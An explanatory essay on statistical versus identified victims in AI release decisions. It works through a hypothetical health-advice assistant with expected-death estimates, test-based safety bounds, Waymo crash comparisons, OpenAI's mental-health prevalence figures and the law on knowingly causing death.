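# Statistical and Identified Victims in AI Release Decisions

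## What statistical and identified victims are

The distinction between statistical and identified victims comes from "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling compared two appeals for help. In one, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and small change pours into the post office to save her. In the other, the public learns that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die preventably. Schelling wrote that few people would "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks" over the hospitals. Yet the tax may well save more life than the operation, which extends the girl's life by less than a year.

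Schelling meant to write only about the hospital patients. In his opening paragraph, quoted in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007), he said his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death". Economists have since built on the essay to put a money value on small cuts in risk.

An identified victim is a particular person whom decision-makers know to be in danger or already harmed. A statistical victim is someone a decision will harm but whom nobody can identify when making it. Statistical victims are as real as identified ones. The related term "statistical life" is looser. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, Heinzerling (2000) found two meanings of it in writing on regulation: a life that somebody is expected to lose, and a sum of small risks that doesn't represent any actual person. The term "statistical victim" corresponds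 to the first meaning.

The distinction arises whenever developers release an AI system to a large number of people. Suppose a health-advice assistant has ten million users and usually gives sound answers, but occasionally tells someone with early signs of a heart attack to lie down and rest. Before release, its developer can predict that some users will die this way, but not which ones.

### Four things that "identified" can mean

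Suppose a roof fall has trapped a miner. The rescuers know his name, and he will almost certainly die unless they reach him. The accident has already happened to him, and the danger is present. A programme to install better roof supports in the same mine will also save a life sooner or later, but nobody knows whose. Each worker's risk is small, the accident has not yet happened, and the danger lies in the future. According to a passage reproduced by Econlib, Schelling observed that communities often spend millions of dollars to save someone trapped in a mine but refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year.

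The usual examples differ in all four respects at once, so the word "identified" blurs the distinctions among the four. Small changes to the mine example show how each respect can vary separately.

The first consideration is whether anyone knows who the person is. If the rescuers have lost the shift list, they may know only that one of two hundred workers is under the rock, but that man is still dying and still needs digging out. Conversely, the mine's manager can name everyone on the payroll without knowing which of them next year's accident will kill. A list of the people exposed is not a list of victims, which matters for AI companies that hold an account record for every user.

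Whether a victim can be named is separate from how large a risk each person bears. If five workers under a bad roof each have a one in five chance of dying, one will die on average. If 5,000 workers each have a one in 5,000 chance, the average is also one death. Nobody can name the victim in either case, but the risk is concentrated in the group of five. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, illustrated this with air travel. If 120 people are likely to die in a crash this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but after a crash that kills all 120 people aboard, they are 120 out of 120. On their account, statistical and identified victims lie on a continuum from low risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group.

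How large a risk appears also depends on what the decision-maker knows. People differ in their exposure to a hazard and, because of age, health or genes, in how easily it harms them. Hammitt and Treich describe this as a two-stage lottery in which the first draw gives each person a level of risk and the second determines who dies. Until someone learns the result of the first draw, everybody appears to face the same risk and the lives at stake are statistical. Once someone learns it, the lives are identified, or nearly so, if the differences in risk are large. The developer of the health assistant might discover, for instance, that users with heart disease bear most of the danger. It could then no longer describe the risk as small and evenly spread, even though it still would not know any victim's name.

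Victims also differ in whether chance has already selected them. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, call a victim "determined" once this has happened, so next year's victims are undetermined. Their experiments on sympathy tested this narrow difference, telling people nothing about who the victim was. The worker missing from the lost shift list is determined but unknown, as is a user who received a dangerous answer from the assistant last night and has not yet acted on it.

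Finally, the timing of the danger can vary while the rest stays fixed. In 1986 the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" for the duty people feel to save those in immediate peril. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes him as saying that "the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed". But a danger can be imminent before its victims are identified, and an identified victim may not be in imminent danger. A miner whose lung disease will kill him in twenty years unless he leaves the dust is identified, but his case is not an emergency. Gas building up beneath a full shift is an emergency, even though nobody can yet say whom it will kill.

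Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, considers what people can find out after a decision as well as what they know when they make it. Some victims can be identified once the harm has happened. Others stay unknown because nobody can trace them, although there is a fact about who they were. In a third group there may be no such fact. Żuradzki suggests that after a large population is vaccinated, it may not be true of any particular person that he or she would have died without the vaccination. Żuradzki calls only this last group "statistical", while most writers use the word for everyone the decision-maker cannot name in advance. The finer division is still useful for AI. A person whom the health assistant misled may turn up later with a saved conversation. A person who saw a doctor a month earlier because of it, and so never had a stroke, will usually be harder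 to find and may not know there is anything to report.

### Why AI releases produce mostly statistical victims

The clearest reason is the number of users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly active users. An accident that happened to one user in a million each week would affect about a thousand people, each of whom would have had good reason beforehand to think the product was safe. A decision made for so many people at once does not deal with individual cases. According to *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis*, Orr and Wolff made this argument about health budgets, saying that all future patients are merely statistical at the level of policy.

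The other reason is that one model serves everybody. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Jason Clinton of the AI company Anthropic as saying that every part of the system serving its model, Claude, loads the same file from a "frozen pristine copy", and that the file does not change afterwards. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers only that doctor's own patients. If a model has the same error, it can reach anyone who asks a similar question. It may not reach all of them, because models choose their words partly at random and users phrase things differently, but it will recur until the developer corrects it.

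Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It recommends imagining that a thousand different users sent the same message. If they all asked which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, a few might mean harm, but most would be curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so answering is probably right. Other requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million would use the answer to harm others.

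Some victims of AI systems are identified, such as a woman whose face somebody has put into a fake video, but most are named only after the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies victims as named, described or unknown. Those labels are based on what the incident material contains, not on what a developer could have known on the day of release.

Victims, whether statistical or identified, may be users or third parties. A user of the health assistant may take the wrong dose, or may give it to a child who has never heard of the product. Users, unlike third parties, chose the tool, even if they didn't fully understand the risk, and Anthropic counts consent among the factors that affect how much weight a harm should get. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which sorted AI incidents by who suffered from them, counted 22 cases of physical harm to vulnerable groups and 14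 to users. These are counts of collected incidents, not rates per user, and a vulnerable person can also be a user.

Harm that a release causes also differs from harm that it fails to prevent. Schelling's two cases both concern rescue, since the donors did not cause the girl's illness. Heinzerling points out that much safety regulation instead addresses deaths caused by other people's activities. Żuradzki likewise distinguishes being more willing to help identified people from being more willing to harm unidentified ones, and notes that psychologists have documented the second tendency less well. An AI release involves both causing and preventing harm, because the assistant's bad advice will kill some people and its good advice will save others, who would go without that advice if the developer withheld the product. Anthropic makes the same point about single answers when it warns against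 treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

The line between causing a death and failing to prevent one is not always clear. If the assistant tells a man with chest pain to rest and he dies, which of the two it did depends largely on the baseline, meaning what would have happened to him without the product. The advice caused his death if he would otherwise have called an ambulance, but if he would have gone to bed anyway, the assistant missed a chance to prevent it.

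### Expected deaths

The usual measure of harm to statistical victims is expected deaths: the number of people exposed, multiplied by each one's chance of being killed. Suppose that each of the health assistant's users runs a one in a million chance per year of dying because of its advice:

10,000,000 users × 1/1,000,000 chance of death per year = 10 expected deaths per year

Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, does the same calculation for a benefit. If cleaner air cuts the risk of early death by one in 500,000 (0.0002 percentage points) for each of a city's million residents, it can be expected to save two lives. The benefit can be correctly described as two expected lives saved or as a very small reduction in each resident's risk, and much of the disagreement over statistical victims is about which description a decision-maker should consider.

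The figure of ten expected deaths is an average, so the actual number may differ. For AI the difference can be large because users share the same model. The average could reflect a steady series of unrelated mistakes, or a one in ten chance of a single hidden fault that would kill a hundred people before anyone noticed it. The figure also doesn't show who bears the risk or how many people the assistant saves.

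### The choices open to a developer

A developer with such an estimate can release the assistant to everyone, limit the release to clinics or to one country, or offer the assistant to the public but block questions about drug doses. Restrictions like these lower the number of people exposed, and the developer may learn something about the risk while fewer people bear it. The developer can also delay the release to test and repair the assistant, but this deprives people who would have benefited in the meantime, and they are statistical people too. If the model runs on computers that the developer controls, the developer can still withdraw it later. Withdrawal cannot bring back anyone who has died, but it stops that service from harming anyone else. It also takes the product away from people who may have come to rely on it.

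Publishing the model's weights is the only one of these choices that the developer cannot undo. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make the model work. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own suitable hardware, retrain it, or remove its safeguards. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies or make anyone switch. It also cannot see the conversations people have with those copies, so it loses one of its main ways of learning that someone has been harmed.

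The health assistant's developer has to answer much the same questions whichever of them it is considering. How many users and bystanders will the product seriously harm, and how many of them would have suffered the same harm without it? If the developer goes ahead knowing that figure, does the law regard it as having knowingly caused the deaths? Is it wrong to put people at such a risk, given who benefits and who agreed to it? How much should the developer spend to prevent one more expected death, and what level of risk, to the public as a whole or to any one person, is too high to go ahead? Would its managers decide differently if they had a photograph of one of the ten? What should they write down so that others can check their reasoning? When a family comes forward with a name and a saved conversation, is that new information that should reopen the decision, or had the developer's estimate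 already included this victim?

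## Estimating how many people a release will harm

A developer has to estimate the harm before release, when nobody has died yet. It first estimates how often people will be exposed to the product and how often an exposure will do harm, then subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway. Next, it estimates how much harm the product will prevent, looks for groups who bear more than their share of the risk, and works out how wrong its estimate could be.

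The health-advice assistant needs a fuller set of numbers from here on. Fifty million people use it, and they ask it 500 million questions a year, about ten each. One answer in ten million causes a death:

500,000,000 answers × 1/10,000,000 = 50 deaths per year

An average user's risk is still one in a million a year, but there are now five times as many users as in the earlier version of the example. The assistant also prevents 150 deaths a year, mostly by persuading people to see a doctor sooner. Of the 50 deaths, 20 occur among the 200,000 users threatened by a rare interaction between two drugs, which the assistant sometimes misses. A real developer would know none of this at the outset, except perhaps the number of users.

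### Counting exposures

An exposure is an occasion on which the product could do harm. For a car it is usually a mile. For the assistant it might be an answer, a conversation or a year of use. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo take a test for choosing the measure from insurance. The measure should rise in direct proportion to the expected loss, and it should be easy to obtain and check. Counting answers meets this test better than counting accounts, since someone who asks fifty questions runs more risk than someone who signed up and never came back. Counting only answers about chest pain or drug doses would track the expected loss more closely, but the developer would have to sort conversations by subject and would make mistakes.

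A count of harms can mislead without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the US road safety regulator recorded 537 incidents of injury or property damage involving driverless cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The cars had not necessarily become more dangerous. Waymo, which accounts for roughly half the miles, passed 100 million in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, so it drove as far in those seven months as in all the years before. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data to work out a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that nobody can tell how common crashes are for the other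 companies. Outsiders have much the same problem with chatbots, because they can collect reports of people harmed but only the companies know how many conversations took place.

Both sides of a comparison also have to use the same units. Waymo gives an example from 2022, when American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make an average fleet look about 75% worse than human drivers. Comparing the assistant's deaths per answer with a clinic's deaths per appointment would instead make the assistant look too safe, because a worried person may ask ten questions where a patient makes one appointment.

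### What clean tests can prove

A harm rate of one in ten million is far too low for ordinary testing to measure. Suppose doctors grade 100,000 of the assistant's answers, can recognise a fatal one, and find none. According to the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The rule comes from asking how bad the product could be and still pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would be a one in twenty fluke:

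(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For the assistant, 100,000 clean tests therefore leave room for

3/100,000 × 500,000,000 = 15,000 deaths per year.

That is an upper bound, not a forecast. But the tests barely distinguish a good product from a very bad one. An assistant that kills 50 people a year would pass all 100,000 tests 99% of the time. One that kills 500 would pass 90% of the time, and one that kills 5,000 would still pass more than a third of the time.

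The developer needs 30 million tests without a failure to bring the ceiling down to one in ten million. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly one in ten million would average three failures in that many tests, and would have none only one time in twenty. The developer can therefore expect to prove that its product meets the limit only if the product's true rate is well below the limit.

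The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand questions asked a hundred times each are not 100,000 independent tests, because they will all miss a fault that affects one unusual drug name if no question mentions that name.

Since nobody dies in a test, graders in practice look for dangerous answers, which are more common than fatal ones. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, that one in ten people who get such an answer follow it, and that one in ten of those die. That is again one death per ten million answers. If 300,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, that is enough to bound the rate of dangerous answers at one in 100,000. Bounding the death rate directly would take a hundred times as many tests. However, these tests don't measure how many people follow dangerous answers or how many of those die. If half of the users followed dangerous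 advice instead of a tenth, 250 people a year would die instead of 50.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to travel 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported. This again follows from the rule of three, since three divided by 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to cover the distance.

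Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 55 deaths and a fleet 20% safer in about 44, but chance alone commonly changes a count of that size by six or seven. The paper also criticises RAND and two companies for assuming a bell curve, which describes small numbers of crashes badly. This objection applies to the comparison with human drivers but not to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial calculation above.

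Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the public began using the cars. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly by carrying passengers. That is almost exactly the distance in their headline calculation.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Testers usually put each question to a model once and record whether the answer was safe. But a model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and dangerously once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to use the probability of a dangerous answer, which a single answer doesn't reveal.

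For each test question, the researchers estimate its elicitation probability, the probability that a single answer will show the bad behaviour. They can sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour or, with less computation, calculate the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They keep the ten questions with the highest probabilities, because much of the danger at release comes from the worst questions. The worst question in a thousand is riskier than the worst in a hundred. This increase is fairly regular, so they fit a line to it and extend the line to the number of questions they expect after release.

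The regularity appears once they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for record floods, suggests that the share of questions scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is large:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The ten highest scores give a and b. Setting S to 1/n then gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that only one question in n will exceed. Reversing the conversion turns that score back into a probability.

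For example, suppose that one test question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 questions to draw out the bad answer about one time in 60, even though the worst question in a test of 1,000 did so only about one time in 10,000.

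The same fitted line gives the chance of at least one bad answer among n questions, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single question is very likely to get a bad answer, because small probabilities accumulate. The health assistant's developer would instead want the expected number of bad answers, which is the sum of the probabilities.

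To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the results for the remaining questions. Their forecasts for the worst question came within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse at 90,000 questions, made from only 900, were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But across all settings, forecasts for the worst question were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A smaller experiment, which sampled complete answers and searched them for telltale words, gave much closer forecasts.

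Even a tenfold error in either direction would turn the estimate of 50 deaths from the assistant into a range from 5 to 500. A developer could take that range as a warning that a clean test has missed something, but it is much too coarse for deciding what a safeguard is worth.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they forecast at most a thousandfold increase in scale, because checking anything larger would have cost too much, and that they assume questions after release come from the same mix as the test questions. The assistant would need a 5,000-fold forecast, from 100,000 test questions to 500 million. The assumption about the mix may also fail, because people who take an unusual pair of drugs make up only 0.4% of the assistant's users, and a test of 100 typical questions would include none from them about two times in three.

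Later work shows that the second limit is serious. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that the forecast can be far too low whenever the test set lacks a rare kind of input that real use contains. It also reports a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, in which the method underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models. As a remedy, the paper proposes training the model so that its near-failures are a better guide to its worst failures. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two small experimental settings.

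Other researchers have tried to sample rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it, which makes it possible to estimate a tiny probability from relatively few samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for prompts and replies that pass increasingly high thresholds of severity, and estimates how often ordinary prompts would lead to the worst of them. The method worked on twelve models, but the behaviour tested was runaway use of computing resources, which has little in common with medical advice. The paper notes that OpenAI's simulation of how people will use its models also loses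 precision once events are rare enough.

These methods have made the probability of a dangerous answer, the first link in the chain, much easier to estimate than when clean tests were the only evidence. They don't show what a person does after reading the answer, or what would have happened to that person without it.

### Comparing with a baseline

Suppose 80 users die in a year soon after following wrong advice from the assistant, and 30 of them would have died anyway, because their illness was too far advanced or because they would never have called a doctor. The assistant caused the other 50 deaths. An investigator may be able to work out the number 50 by comparing these users with similar people who did not have the assistant, but still not know which 50 of the 80 users died because of it.

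The fairest comparison would be a trial in which the developer offered the assistant to a random half of the 50 million people who want it, but the effect on deaths would be too small to detect. If eight people in a thousand die each year of all causes, about 200,000 would die in each half. The assistant would cause 25 deaths and prevent 75 in the half that had it, so 50 fewer people would die. Chance alone would commonly make the two halves differ by about 600 deaths.

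The harm is easier to detect with a narrower outcome, such as deaths from the drug interaction. If the interaction normally killed four of the 200,000 people at risk each year, investigators could expect about two such deaths in the half of the trial without the assistant and twelve in the half with it. They would probably notice the difference, but they would have to know in advance to look for these deaths.

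What the other half would do without the assistant also matters. Some would see a doctor, search the web or do nothing, and many would now ask a different chatbot. If four in five users would otherwise turn to an equally good and equally dangerous rival, withdrawing the assistant would change nothing for them. Compared with that baseline, the assistant causes 10 deaths and prevents 30. A developer can use either this baseline or one with no AI, but has to use the same one for harms and benefits. Claiming 150 lives saved compared with no AI and only 10 deaths compared with rival chatbots would be misleading.

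A claim that a release prevented deaths needs as much evidence as a claim that it caused them. A grateful message from someone who went to hospital on the assistant's advice proves little, since that person might have gone anyway or had nothing seriously wrong. The developer would need to know how many people went only because of the assistant and how much the earlier treatment improved their chances of survival. If 3,000 people went only because of the assistant, and earlier treatment raised each one's chance of survival by five percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is 150.

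Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, and another that frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Subtracting the first from the second would hide a problem that could be fixed. Early airbags were dangerous to certain occupants, such as people sitting out of position, and manufacturers redesigned them. The assistant's developer has the same reason to report 50 deaths caused and 150 prevented, instead of a net 100 lives saved.

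### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

No other AI system in public use has a safety record as well documented as Waymo's. The company published its method in peer-reviewed papers, the most recent of which covered 56.7 million miles, and it keeps applying the method to new data. These are the results for the 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
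|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures include every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the car. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small number, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is therefore between about 85% and 99%. Crashes with any injury are much more common, so the same calculation gives a narrower range of roughly 79% to 85%.

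Those ranges account only for chance. The benchmark could also be wrong, and building it takes a lot of judgement. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures, because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. The company accepts that under-reporting may vary from city to city, and that it cannot easily calculate an uncertainty range for the correction. Without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% below the benchmark.

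In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of every reported crash and kept those that they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. Waymo had 64 such crashes in the 50 million driverless miles it drove up to the end of 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the human rate (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a known, non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

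Both analyses find that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but their estimates differ considerably, above all in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The benchmarks cover different periods. Teoh and colleagues also used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts that its taxis serve. Scanlon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which that sort of weighting alone raised the expected crash rate in San Francisco by more than 30% over the county average. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo's overall crash rate in the city was only 35% below that of human drivers, though its injury rate was still about three quarters lower. The finding of fewer injuries per mile therefore holds under both benchmarks despite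 the fivefold difference between them, but the exact percentage reduction depends on which one is used.

Teoh and colleagues caution that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. They also caution that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it a fair description of how people drive, whether or not it is the right standard for release.

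The evidence is still weakest for deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS study's figures for human drivers support this. They imply about one vehicle in a fatal crash per 45 million miles, or only about six over Waymo's total distance. The study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same record.

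A crash rate per mile also doesn't account for miles that nobody would otherwise have driven. On Waymo's figures, a driverless taxi prevents about three injury crashes for every million miles it replaces a human driver, but adds about 0.7 for every million miles it carries people who would have stayed at home. Extra miles would have to outnumber replaced ones by more than four to one before injury crashes increased, which seems unlikely, but Teoh and colleagues are right that more traffic would reduce the benefit.

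### Why OpenAI's figures do not measure harm

The best-known figures on chatbots and serious harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes changes the company made to ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that these shares amounted to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the shares have held, the numbers are at least 1.5 million and 700,000.

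OpenAI called the estimates rough and warned that the categories overlap, so the two numbers cannot be added. Weekly figures cannot be added together either, because the same person may appear in more than one week. Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would have raised 800,000 false alarms a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

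But even perfect detection would measure only prevalence, meaning how many people show signs of a condition at a given time, and not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the 1.2 million would have been in crisis without it. Some may have felt worse after the conversation, and others may have called a helpline because of it. The figure is consistent with a product that caused many deaths, prevented many, or did both. Lawsuits over particular deaths cannot settle the matter either, because they describe individual cases and not how often such deaths occur.

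Estimating harm from prevalence requires knowing how often the model replied badly to people in danger and how often a bad reply caused harm. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million got a bad reply, and one in a thousand of those died because of it, the result would be about one death a week. OpenAI's estimates supply only the 1.2 million. OpenAI also says that the new model gives 65% to 80% fewer replies that fall short of what it wants, but a percentage reduction does not give the number of people harmed. The company's published test scores do not give that number either. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI made the tests deliberately hard and that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying those error rates by the number of users in crisis would probably greatly overestimate the number of bad replies.

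What the figures do provide is an exposure count for people at unusually high risk, and few developers have published anything like it.

### Finding the people at higher risk

The health assistant's users include a group of this kind, whose higher risk is not visible in the average. Twenty deaths a year among its 200,000 members is a risk of one in 10,000, compared with about one in 1.7 million for everyone else. Members of the group are therefore more than 160 times as likely as other users to die because of the assistant, and they make up 40% of its victims.

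Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the danger to this group. If its members each ask ten questions a year, like everyone else, the assistant gives a fatal answer to about one in 100,000 of their questions. A test of 100,000 typical questions would include about 400 of theirs, with about a one in 250 chance of a fatal answer among them. If the developer wrote all 100,000 questions from the group's point of view, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fatal answer. With 300,000 such questions and no fatal answers, it could bound the group's rate at one in 100,000. Bounding the whole population's rate at one in ten million would take 30 million questions without a fatal answer, a hundred times as many.

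To do that, the developer has to suspect that the group exists. Pharmacists, records of bad reactions to drugs, and the developer's own near misses are more likely to point to it than random testing. The search is worth considerable effort because a safeguard for a single pair of drugs could prevent up to 20 of the 50 deaths while affecting very few users.

Examining too many groups can also mislead, because each group contains fewer events and some will look alarming by chance. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That estimate was based on only three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far lower or far higher than the human rate. Waymo's much larger data set shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The two measures are not identical, but the early figure now looks like statistical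 noise.

### Stating the uncertainty

A developer that reports "50 deaths a year" without a range leaves out much of what it knows. Even if the rate is exactly right, the count will vary from year to year, usually between about 36 and 64. This variation is the easiest part of the uncertainty to calculate and by far the smallest. A forecast from test questions could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and there may be no measurement of how many users follow bad advice. If the developer has only its 100,000 tests without a failure, it must say, to be honest, that they do not rule out thousands of deaths.

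The average can also hide different kinds of risk. Unrelated errors might kill about 50 people every year. A one in twenty chance each year that a single hidden fault kills 1,000 people has the same average, but in most years nobody would die. Since every user shares the same model, the developer should say which of these risks it thinks it faces, or how likely it thinks each is.

Some of this uncertainty will shrink after release, because real use supplies exposures far faster than any test. People will ask the assistant roughly 42 million questions in its first month, more than the 30 million clean tests that the developer could not afford. If the estimate is right, about four people will die because of the answers. But the developer will learn of those deaths only if somebody connects them with a conversation.

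## Whether the law treats predicted harm as knowingly caused

The developer of the health-advice assistant expects it to kill about 50 people a year. If the company releases the assistant and the prediction comes true, the company will have caused deaths it predicted, which in ordinary speech sounds like knowingly killing people. Criminal law usually treats a knowing killing as murder. Yet carmakers, drug companies and railways make similar predictions, and prosecutors do not charge them with murder when those predictions come true. Almost everyone thinks the prosecutors are right, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

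### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have since borrowed from, grades it in four steps. For a result such as a death, they work like this:

- **Purpose:** causing the death is the person's conscious object.
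- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause the death, whether or not they want it.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of death.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

For recklessness and negligence, the person's behaviour must also fall grossly below the standard the law expects. A common classroom example of knowledge without purpose is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He knows the crew will die, though he would be happy for them to survive.

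Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder. Killing recklessly is manslaughter, unless it shows extreme indifference to human life, in which case it is also murder. Killing negligently is negligent homicide, a lesser crime.

The Code requires less certainty for knowing a fact than for knowing a result. A person knows that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe it does not. So a developer could "know" that its model contains a fault even if it is far from "practically certain" that the fault will kill anyone.

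Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. There is no separate category of knowing murder, so judges have had to decide when foresight counts as intention. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who fractured his skull and died. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that a substantial risk was not enough and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. If a defendant did not aim to cause serious harm, the jury may find intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised it. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) that even then the jury does not have to find intention.

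Whether a killing is murder often depends on whether the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether members of the public could sort defendants into the Code's categories. Participants could usually tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart, even without the legal definitions, but they did not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. A jury trying a developer that had predicted deaths would have to make that distinction.

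### Why a literal reading goes too far

The Code's definition of knowledge doesn't specify whose death the defendant must foresee. Read literally, it covers the assistant's developer. If unrelated errors kill 50 people in an average year, the chance of a year without a death is e⁻⁵⁰, effectively zero. The developer is therefore practically certain that its conduct will kill somebody.

But whether the developer meets this test depends heavily on how long a period the court considers. The assistant gives about 1.4 million answers on its first day, with a 13% chance that at least one of them will be fatal. The chance of at least one fatal answer rises to 95% after 22 days and 99% after 34 days, even though neither the product nor the developer's attitude has changed.

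The result of the test also depends on the size of the company. If a hundred companies offered the same model and split the large developer's users evenly, with 500,000 each, each company would expect half a death a year and would have a 39% chance of causing at least one. None would be practically certain of killing anyone, although together they would cause as many deaths as the large developer. A company with only 100,000 users could make its product five times as dangerous and face the same 39% chance. Applied literally, the test would find that the large developer knowingly caused death but acquit the small company, even though each of the small company's users faced five times the risk.

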